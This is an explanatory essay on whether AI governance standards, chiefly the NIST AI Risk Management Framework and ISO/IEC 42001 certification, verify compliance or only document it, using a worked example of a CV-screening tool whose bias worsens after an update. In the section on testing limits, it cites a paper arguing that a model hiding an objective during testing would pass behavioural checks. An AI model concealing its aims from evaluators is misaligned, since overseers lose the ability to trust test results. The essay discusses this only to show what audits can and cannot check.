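# Whether AI governance standards verify compliance or only document it

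## What it means to verify compliance

AI governance standards are published requirements or recommendations for how organisations should build, buy and run artificial intelligence systems. Some are voluntary guides, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others are law, such as the European Union's AI Act or New York City's rules on hiring software. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from two international standards bodies, is also voluntary, but a company that follows it can have an outside auditor certify that it does. The details differ a lot, but most standards require or recommend that an organisation assess the risks of its systems, test them, keep records and fix what goes wrong.

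An organisation documents compliance when it records that it has met a requirement. Verifying compliance means checking that claim with evidence that does not rest on the organisation's word alone. For example, a company might record the results of its annual bias test on its hiring software, and an outsider could verify them by running the test and getting the same results. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a company can satisfy the letter of a statute with self-attestation, documents or an internal review, while an independent checker would still struggle to confirm the underlying claim.

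ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim, and a specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether broad or detailed. EU law defines conformity assessment in nearly the same way, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. ISO/IEC 17000 defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence" and applies it to events that have already happened or results already obtained, so verification in this sense can't cover what an AI system will do in the future.

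*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, divides verification into steps. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object being assessed meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. An attestation is a self-declaration if the object's provider issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Some schemes also include surveillance, repeating some of the checks to keep the attestation valid.

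### A hiring tool that changes after its test

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and picks which applicants go forward to interview. Before release the company tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and the tool selects 500 of the men and 450 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that goes forward, so here it is 50% for men and 45% for women. The impact ratio, as *The Rules of the City of New York* define it, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

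0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

The company puts 0.90 in its technical file, and the figure is correct.

Then the developers update the model. Over the following months, another 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the live tool, which selects 500 men and 350 women. The impact ratio is now 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The tool selected 100 fewer women than in the test, and chance is a poor explanation because it would seldom change the count by more than about 45 in groups this size. The new ratio is also below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. These results don't prove unlawful discrimination, since the live applicants may differ from those in the test, but someone should investigate them.

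Nobody has lied, because the technical file still reports 0.90 and describes the old version accurately. The important question for any governance framework is therefore who would notice that the figure is now 0.70, and when.

### Four questions to ask of a compliance claim

Whether anyone notices a failure to comply depends on what the checker looks at, who the checker is, what method they use, and what happens if they find one.

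A checker can look at the organisation's procedures, at its documents, at the system in tests, or at the system in use. For the hiring tool, these give different answers:

| What the checker looks at | What the checker finds after the update |
|---|---|
| Procedures | A written policy of testing for bias before a product's release, which staff followed |
| Documents | A test report with an impact ratio of 0.90 |
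| The system in tests | 0.90 for the old version; about 0.70 for the new one, if someone repeats the test and the model is the cause |
| The system in use | 500 men and 350 women selected, a ratio of 0.70 |

A rule that tells a company to "have an audit" without saying what the auditor must examine could refer to any of the four rows. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a catalogue of AI rules, therefore excludes any duty to audit at a stated frequency if the rule does not specify what the auditor examines.

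Standards writers disagree about what to certify. Notes in an early draft of ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a guide for people who design certification schemes for AI, record the disagreement. Some contributors wanted to certify the AI system together with the management system of the organisation behind it, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to manage its AI work. Others did not want to rely on management systems at all. They objected that an organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and may set a lower standard than other people would accept.

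Testing the system directly also has limits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which means being able to choose the system's inputs and observe its outputs. What the auditor finds this way comes from the system itself. But outputs do not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so auditors still have reason to examine procedures. Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests are enough to verify claims about bias, but not the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. A falling selection rate in the hiring tool is easier to detect than a hidden objective, so a framework that misses the first is unlikely to catch the second.

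ISO/IEC classify checkers by their relation to the object being checked. The first party is whoever provides the object, here the company that sells the hiring tool. A second party has a user's interest in the object, like an employer considering buying the tool. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An outside consultant who carries out internal audits for a company, under its control, is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC list regulators as examples of second parties because they represent users' interests. But a regulator can often demand records and impose fines, which a customer cannot, so it makes sense to treat public authorities as a fourth kind of checker.

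"Third-party" is used in more than one sense. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, which still allows the audited company to pay the auditor. Cen and Alur call an independent auditor hired by the company "external" and reserve "third-party" for people it did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A company that advertises a third-party audit may therefore mean something weaker than its customers assume. Accreditation, a formal finding that a certifier is competent and impartial, exists partly to address this concern.

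The methods range from easy to laborious. A self-declaration can be a bare statement or be supported by many test reports, some from independent laboratories. In a documentation review, the assessor reads policies, records and technical files without running the system. Auditors may also interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the policy. Testing means running the system and measuring the result, and monitoring means repeating those measurements while people use the system.

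In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) reduce much of this to a choice between direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests, and indirect verification, where the company runs them and the auditor judges the evidence. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own procedure on indirect verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because, they argue, auditors who run tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge those tests. The argument has some merit, but they all work for BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, and a cheaper audit is easier to sell. An auditor who only reads the company's evidence also depends on the company to run a new test after the update, and without one could work carefully and still sign off on 0.90.

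Timing matters at least as much as method here. A thorough independent test the day before release would also give 0.90. A yearly retest would detect the drop, though possibly most of a year late, while a monthly count of who gets an interview could detect it within weeks.

What happens after someone finds the 0.70 also matters. They might be able to withdraw a certificate, fine the company or take the tool off the market, or they might only be able to write a memo. Carnahan and Phelps tie the acceptability of self-declaration to these consequences. They write that it is generally used where a failure would do little damage, where suitable penalties exist for selling products that do not conform, or where someone can pull those products from the market. For children's products, by contrast, US regulators combine independent testing with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and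 recalls. Publicity can also be a consequence. Lam and colleagues observe that most AI auditors publish neither their findings nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and that an audit without public or regulatory pressure gives the company little reason to change anything.

### Meeting a requirement, reducing harm and causing an improvement

A properly conducted check can show that a company has met a requirement. Concluding that the standard works also takes evidence that the requirement reduces harm, and separate evidence that the standard caused the improvement.

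A company can meet a requirement that misses the danger. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot with a dangerous heating element can pass an electrical safety standard that covers only the cord. For the hiring tool, a requirement to "measure the impact ratio before release and record it" would have the same problem. The company measured and recorded the ratio before release, but this did not help the women who applied after the update.

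The causal claim is harder to establish. Imagine that ten companies obtain a certificate for the way they manage AI and ten others do not. A year later an outsider measures all their hiring tools and finds an average impact ratio of 0.88 among the certified companies and 0.78 among the rest. The certificate seems to be worth 0.10. Now suppose that the same outsider had also measured the tools before any company applied:

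| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified companies | 0.87 | 0.88 | +0.01 |
| Uncertified companies | 0.77 | 0.78 | +0.01 |

The whole gap existed before certification. Companies that already took more care over bias sought the certificate, and it had no visible effect in these numbers. This is a selection effect, a difference between certified and uncertified organisations that existed before certification and that certification did not cause. The initial difference can also favour uncertified companies. If companies mostly seek certificates after a scandal, they start out worse than their rivals, and a simple comparison a year later will hide whatever good the certificate did.

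The table also shows why a before-and-after measure needs a comparison group. The certified companies in the top row improved by 0.01, but the uncertified companies improved by the same amount, perhaps because everyone had bought a better language model from the same supplier. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero for the certificate. Even this estimate can mislead if the companies that signed up were already improving faster than the others. The most reliable remedy is to assign certification at random, which is rarely possible with a voluntary standard.

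The source of the numbers also matters. If the companies had supplied their own impact ratios, those with a certificate to protect would have had a reason to pick flattering samples, and a rise from 0.87 to 0.95 might reflect the choice of samples and no change in who gets interviews. Measurements by a regulator or a researcher, or complaints from rejected applicants, do not have this weakness. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether the standard worked or failed.

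### What documents are good for

Paperwork is still useful, because an outsider has very little to check at a company with no records. They cannot tell which version of the model went live in which month, what data the developers tested it on, or whether anybody saw a warning and ignored it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes good records as a file in which a test report or process record backs each claim, with cross-references that an assessor can follow without the company's help, and a log of changes made after deployment.

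Documentation can also expose faults. If a form requires the women's selection rate, someone has to calculate it, and a team that has no figure to enter discovers that it never ran the test. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a company that finds and fixes a fault has little reason to announce it.

Problems arise when people expect documents to do more than they can. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that model cards, short published descriptions of an AI model, capture its properties at one point in time. It attributes this to their purpose, which is to inform readers, not to block a release. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which deals with job-matching software, makes a similar point about assessment catalogues, the structured lists of questions that companies use to prepare for the EU's AI Act. A catalogue can organise a company's documents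 and tests, but completing it does not establish that the system complies.

The change log would be the most useful document for the hiring tool. An assessor who opened it would see that the 0.90 result predates the current model and could ask for a new test. But someone still has to open the log and decide which changes are big enough to void the old result. That decision is hard. In the June 2024 draft of the ISO/IEC guide to certification schemes, the clause on patches and updates consisted of a drafting note that began "Not sure how to tackle this", followed by the question of how far an update could go before the system needed a fresh assessment. By August 2026 the guide had become a formal draft standard, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework* (2026), open for public comment until 3 November.

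## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary adoption without an assessor

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary resource for managing AI risks. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework is meant for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

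NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the four functions at the core of the framework. Govern covers the policies, training and lines of responsibility that the other three depend on. Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to a count on the legal site JD Supra. Each subcategory is a sentence or two describing a desired result, such as having an inventory of AI systems. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve these results.

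Organisations can also write profiles, which adapt the framework to one sector or technology. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

### From one subcategory to a record

In Measure 2.11, the subcategory most relevant to the hiring tool, NIST asks that fairness and bias, as identified under Map, "are evaluated and results are documented". The wording does not specify who evaluates them, what they measure or what result is good enough.

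In its more detailed Playbook, NIST advises an organisation to identify the kinds of harm its system could do and the groups it could affect, including overlapping groups such as older women, and then to quantify the harm. One suggested metric is demographic parity, which holds when every group has the same selection rate. The organisation also decides how large a difference it will accept and what it will do if the difference exceeds that limit, and it monitors the system's outputs against the limit. The entry ends with questions that organisations "can document", including how often to check that the system is still accurate and unbiased.

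For the company that sells the hiring tool, the resulting record might look like this:

| Suggestion in the Playbook | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Identify the harm and the groups | Qualified women miss out on interviews; compare women with men |
| Choose a metric | Impact ratio |
| Define the acceptable difference | A ratio of 0.80 or higher |
| Define the action if the limit is crossed | Withdraw the new version and investigate |
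| Report the result | 0.90 for version 1, from a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women |
| Set an interval for checking | Every new version, and monthly in use |

The company itself decided every entry in the right-hand column except the 0.90, and even that figure depends on which CVs it chose for the test. A record like this still has some value beyond describing the test, because a company that wrote down a limit of 0.80 in January will find it awkward to argue in June that 0.70 is fine.

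### No pass mark, no assessor, no certificate

The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. It says organisations should follow any limit that a law or industry rule already sets, and define a reasonable one themselves where none exists. NIST intended to help them do this, but in July 2026 its roadmap for the framework still listed guidance on reasonable risk tolerances as work to be done. Organisations do not have to reduce even the risks they rank as high priority, because the responses listed under the framework's Manage function include accepting a risk.

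NIST also sets no minimum for how much of the framework an organisation must apply. It writes that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may select from the categories and subcategories. In its FAQ, NIST tells users that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them. A company could write thorough policies under Govern, do little under Measure, and still be using the framework as NIST allows.

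Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A colleague from another team is therefore enough, which makes this a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. NIST says that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require such a review or appoint anyone to do it. No one issues an official certificate either, and *NIST AI RMF 101*, a guide from the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists the lack of one as a main difference from ISO/IEC 42001.

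A company that calls itself "aligned with the AI RMF" is therefore making a self-declaration. Google described its governance programme as "aligned with the AI RMF approach" in one of the endorsements that NIST collected on its website in 2023. Workday, which makes human-resources software, called the framework "a concrete benchmark". Microsoft praised its attention to impact assessments and testing, and said it was already applying these approaches through its own internal standard. These statements may all be true, but the selection effect applies here too: if a company was already doing what NIST recommends, its alignment is no evidence that the framework changed anything.

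The endorsements also don't show how widely companies use the framework. A survey could, if it stated who answered and what counted as use. Without a definition of use, a firm that borrowed one suggestion from the Playbook and a firm that worked through all 72 subcategories could both truthfully answer yes, so an adoption percentage without a stated method means very little.

### Effectiveness and the current revision

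NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a half-page chapter of version 1.0, states that evaluations of the framework's effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities". These will include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are. In the meantime, the chapter encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has made them better at managing risk.

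The same chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better processes, clearer documentation, a stronger culture of risk management and more capacity for testing. All nine concern the organisation rather than results such as fewer wrong decisions or a smaller gap between men and women, though an organisation that tests more might well achieve those too.

More than three years later, the July 2026 roadmap still listed measuring effectiveness among the work NIST planned to do with outside experts. This is difficult partly because the framework is voluntary and has no certificates, so there is no register of adopters. A researcher comparing adopters with other companies would have to rely on companies' own accounts of whether and how much they use the framework.

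NIST has kept working on how to test AI systems, which is separate from testing whether the framework helps. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method called the TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. It sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. That could produce better evidence for a Measure record, but the organisation again chooses what to look for.

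NIST is revising the framework. In version 1.0, it promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, but the White House intervened first. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. NIST will probably remove the category Govern 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice does not list fairness and bias for removal, so Measure 2.11, which covers them, may remain, perhaps with different wording.

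### What following the framework is worth in court

A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal weight by rewarding companies that follow it. Colorado tried this in its 2024 AI Act, which required deployers (organisations using AI for important decisions about people) to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a deployer could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF.

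An employer using the hiring tool would therefore have had to show that it ran such a programme. Its evidence would have been policies, assessments and records like the one in the table above, and a state lawyer could have argued that these were thin or that nobody followed them. An outsider would then have been judging the paperwork, which NIST never does. But the argument would still have been mainly about the programme, and the tool's treatment of women would have been at most a reason to doubt the programme.

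The act never took effect, so no court had to decide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, which let a company escape liability despite a violation. These changes also ended the AI RMF's special place in Colorado law.

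Companies will instead have to prove that they met more specific duties. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the main ones. A deployer must tell people before it uses the technology for a major decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and give them a way to ask for human review. These duties are easier to check than a risk management programme because a rejected applicant knows whether she received an explanation, although she won't learn from it how the tool treats women as a group.

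Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define the phrase. The Chamber's members want more certainty that they won't face penalties, but the vagueness is also a problem for applicants, because they can't sue under the act.

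Texas still rewards the use of a framework under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. In court it would have to prove both. The discovery condition is sensible because it gives companies a reason to look for faults. "Substantially complies" is harder to apply, because a judge would have to decide how much of the profile a company must follow when NIST lets users adopt as much or as little as they like. The act also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change the terms of the defence by publishing a new one.

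The hiring company might never need this defence. The Texas act prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough on its own to show intent. An impact ratio of 0.70 is evidence only of a disparate impact.

### Can a firm follow the framework without learning whether its system is safe?

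Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that an organisation could comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because NIST specifies no thresholds or decision rules. He contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates instead of asking airlines to map their risks. He proposes a licence to deploy AI systems. A system would receive a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions, including human control and the quality of its logs, and could operate only if every score reached the threshold for that use in that jurisdiction.

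NIST wrote the framework as guidance, not as a licensing scheme. Its users include hospitals, banks and makers of hiring software, and no single threshold would suit all of them. Saparning accepts this by leaving the thresholds to each jurisdiction and domain, so under his scheme someone would still have to work out how safe a CV screener or a power grid needs to be.

He also undersells the Measure function. NIST tells organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly while in operation. Measure 2.6 also calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that often criticises how companies use AI, likewise describes Measure in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* as calling for regular testing of validity, safety, security and fairness, among other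 things. A firm that did all this conscientiously would learn a great deal about its system.

A diligent firm would not get anyone else's view of how much risk is too much. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions of risk tolerance remain unresolved, and it warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Saparning's criticism is therefore too strong as a claim about what such a firm can find out. It works better as a warning to customers and regulators, who hear that a firm follows the framework but cannot tell which parts it used or what limits it chose.

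### The hiring tool under the AI RMF

The framework works as intended if the company follows the record in the table. The company repeats the test on the new version before release or, failing that, counts who gets an interview each month. It finds a ratio near 0.70, below its limit of 0.80, and withdraws the update. Measure 2.4, which calls for monitoring systems in production, supports the monthly count.

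Even here, the company that sells the tool may lack data on who applied and who got through, because employers may hold it. NIST notes that developers and deployers may measure risk differently and that developers may not be open about their methods. Employers may be just as reluctant to share their hiring data, so the company would have to arrange access in its contracts.

A less careful company could set its limit at 0.65 and record 0.70 every month as acceptable. The four-fifths rule would make that limit hard to defend, but no assessor would be there to object. Another company could measure 0.70, record that it accepts the risk, and carry on. A third could adopt only the framework's parts on policies and planning, test once before release, and keep the 0.90 result on file.

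Any of these companies could put "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" on its website. An employer considering the tool would do well to ask for the records that support the claim, starting with the date of the last bias test and the version of the model it covered. NIST gives the employer no right to an answer, but the employer can buy from another company if it doesn't get one.

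## ISO/IEC 42001: certification of an organisation's management system

An employer who wants more than a vendor's own word can ask whether the vendor is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Like the AI RMF, the standard is voluntary, but customers can require it. Sigman (2025), writing for the certification firm Schellman in *ISO 42001*, says Microsoft requires a certificate from some of its suppliers.

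An outside auditor certifies the organisation's management system, not the AI systems it builds or uses. A well-run management system does not prevent a company from selling a biased model, nor is one required to build a good model.

### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same headings as in other ISO management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security.

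| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role (such as producer, provider or user of AI), who has a stake in its AI work, and what the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, choose controls, plan impact assessments and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide people, skills, resources and documents |
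| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, including the risk and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have management review the findings |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system |

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risks, under nine objectives. Under one control, an organisation defines how it will test a system and by what criteria, and under another, how it will monitor the system in operation. Neither control sets a pass mark, so the hiring company would choose its own metric and limit, as it would under the AI RMF.

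An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies each inclusion and omission. A company that only buys AI systems could reasonably leave out the controls on development. The auditor has to be satisfied that the organisation identified the controls needed to address its risks, whereas users of NIST's framework can choose which parts to apply without justifying their choices to anyone.

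The organisation must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. In an ordinary risk assessment, the hiring company might think mainly about lawsuits and lost customers, but this impact assessment requires it to consider the women who don't get interviews. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), also written for Schellman, explains that the impact assessment should come first and feed into risk management. The company carries out both assessments itself, and the auditor judges how it did them.

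### What the certificate covers

A certificate covers only a stated scope, which the organisation proposes. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the scope can be a single department of a larger organisation. A new company that is not yet fully operational may also qualify if it can show it has suitable policies and procedures. An auditor of such a company has little practice to observe and may find no deployed system.

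The organisation can't choose whatever scope it likes, though. Certifiers have to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, and ISO (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the rules of both standards clause by clause. Under these rules, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the hiring company proposed to certify its development team but leave out the people who monitor the live tool, the certifier would have grounds to object.

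ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), written by a certifier for its clients, recommends a specific scope statement that gives the organisation's role, its AI activities and their boundaries, and refers to the statement of applicability. A buyer should read this statement first, because a scope of "Development and monitoring of CV-screening software" covers much more than "AI research at the Leeds office".

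The rules bar a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, and from referring to the certificate in a way that suggests the certifier approved a product. Each AI certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate does not show that any model is accurate, fair or safe, nor does it establish conformity with the EU AI Act, which regulates individual systems.

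Companies' own descriptions can blur the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, writes in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certification demonstrates the use of the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". This fairly describes the controls' purpose, but a hurried customer could take it as a finding about the software.

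*JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft translation of ISO/IEC 42006, includes a template for the certificate. It has spaces for the organisation's name and address, the scope, the version of the statement of applicability, the date of the last on-site audit and the expiry date. The statement of applicability is a separate document, which the certifier must keep confidential unless the client publishes it. An employer can therefore see from a vendor's certificate which version of the statement applies, but has to ask the vendor which controls it leaves out.

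### Who certifies the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation is meant to separate serious certifiers from the rest. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certification before the final draft of the standard was out.

Before accrediting a certifier, an accreditation body reviews its procedures and the competence of its staff, and watches it conduct a real audit. It repeats the assessment every year. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the AI management standard and ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers seeking accreditation in the United States. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, has finished its pilot programme and now takes regular applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. The British certifier BSI issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to KPMG Australia, a month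 before announcing its own accreditation in December 2024.

Accreditation adds a second layer of checking, in which an accreditation body examines how the certifier works. The accreditation body observes only some of the certifier's audits and does not examine the client's AI systems.

### Stage 1: documents and design

Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether it will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit must wait until the client grants access. Otherwise, the auditor may recommend certification without seeing the model's code or training data.

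Stage 1 is largely a documentation review. The auditor reads the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability, and meets the people who run the management system. Tamura says this takes one or two days. The auditor tells the client about any areas of concern, and the client usually has four to twelve weeks to deal with them before stage 2.

### Stage 2: whether people follow the procedures

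In stage 2, the auditor evaluates whether the management system works in practice and confirms that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditor interviews staff, observes them at work and examines records. At the hiring company, this could mean asking a developer what happens before a release, watching someone run the bias test and comparing the developer's answer with last month's test reports. Tamura says stage 2 takes three to nine days or more.

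ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to use interviews, observation and document review, and allows other methods. An auditor could therefore feed CVs into the hiring tool and count the results, but neither standard requires this. The certifier agrees the audit dates with the client in advance, and a guide, who may be one of the client's own staff, normally accompanies each auditor. The guide must not influence or interfere with the audit.

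An auditor who finds that the client has not met a requirement records a nonconformity with the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the client only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Auditors may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would make them consultants on work they later have to judge.

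Someone who took no part in the audit then makes the certification decision. This helps guard against an auditor who has grown too friendly with a client, although the decision-maker relies mostly on what the auditor reports.

### Surveillance, renewal and suspension

The certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, except in a renewal year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. The auditor reviews the client's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier nonconformities and any changes. Surveillance doesn't have to cover the whole management system. Each year it should take about a third as long as the initial audit, and a renewal audit should take at least two thirds as long as a new initial audit would.

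Between visits, the client must tell the certifier without delay about matters that could affect the management system, such as a change of ownership or major changes to its processes. The examples don't include a new version of a model, so the developers of the hiring tool could update it under an unchanged release procedure and reasonably conclude that they had nothing to report.

ISO/IEC 42006 partly fills this gap for high-risk systems and for sensitive uses, including those that affect people's rights. In these cases, the certifier must agree with the client on extra surveillance of the client's own monitoring. The agreement can include parameters that indicate a relevant change in the AI system. If one of them indicates such a change, the certifier must consider whether to step in. This is the closest the scheme comes to checking deployed behaviour, though the client still collects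 the data.

A certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the client refuses the scheduled audits. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client still hasn't resolved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. A customer who asks can find out whether a certificate is still valid, but the audit findings stay confidential.

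### Auditor competence, impartiality and time

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and experience of earlier audits. The text could also be read as requiring the AI year in addition to the four, but either way the minimum is low for someone who may have to judge a bias test. The team must also understand machine learning, data quality and bias, and can bring in technical experts.

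An auditor normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits to lead an audit team. Few people had that experience when the rule appeared, so certifiers may accept three information security audits instead for up to two years after 2025. This is a sensible way to start a new scheme, but some early certificates may come from teams whose leaders had little practice in auditing AI management.

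Certifiers are not allowed to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They are also not allowed to carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. They can, however, charge the client for the certification audit.

The standard's rules set a starting audit time based on the organisation's role and the number of people who work on the AI life cycle. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces part of the table, in which an AI producer with one to ten such people starts at 5 auditor days and one with 86 to 125 starts at 12. The certifier then adjusts the figure for factors such as the number of AI systems, sensitive uses and applicable regulatory frameworks.

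One worked example in the annexes is about a company with 10,500 employees in Australia and Spain. The company uses a purchased AI system to track the working hours and efficiency of all its staff, and 427 people take part in the system's life cycle.

| Step | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| AI user with 426 to 625 people in the life cycle | 11 |
| Second regulatory framework | + 1 |
| One AI system, one sensitive use, one supplier contract, no extra controls | + 0 |
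| Total | 12 |

At eight hours a day, this comes to 96 hours. Normally at least 70% of that time, about 67 hours, should go to the audit itself, on site or by remote link, and the rest to planning and writing the report. Two auditors would each spend a little over four days with the company. In that time they have to cover the whole management system, and how the tool treats the 10,500 people it tracks is only one part of it.

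Headcount is a convenient starting point for setting audit time because a certifier can establish it before the audit, but it's a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. Ten people can build a hiring tool that screens a million applicants, and their audit time would still start from 5 days.

The annexes also offer two optional ways of adjusting audit time, which can give very different results. For example, a producer with 100 people and 40 dissimilar AI systems starts at 12 days. Under the first method, the certifier adds one or two days for every system beyond five, which adds 35 to 70 days and brings the total to between 47 and 82 before any other additions. Under the second, the certifier scores the company's complexity and adjusts the total by a percentage, which at most doubles it to 24 days. The examples in the annexes involve only one or two AI systems, so the difference hardly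 shows there. For a company with dozens of systems, the choice of method could determine whether the auditor has time to look at most of them or only a few.

### What a sample of five can miss

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to gather information by "appropriate sampling". Tamura writes that the initial audit covers all the controls in scope and that sampling is more common in surveillance audits. But an auditor can cover every control without looking at every AI system. To check the control on testing, for instance, the auditor might ask for the test reports of a few systems.

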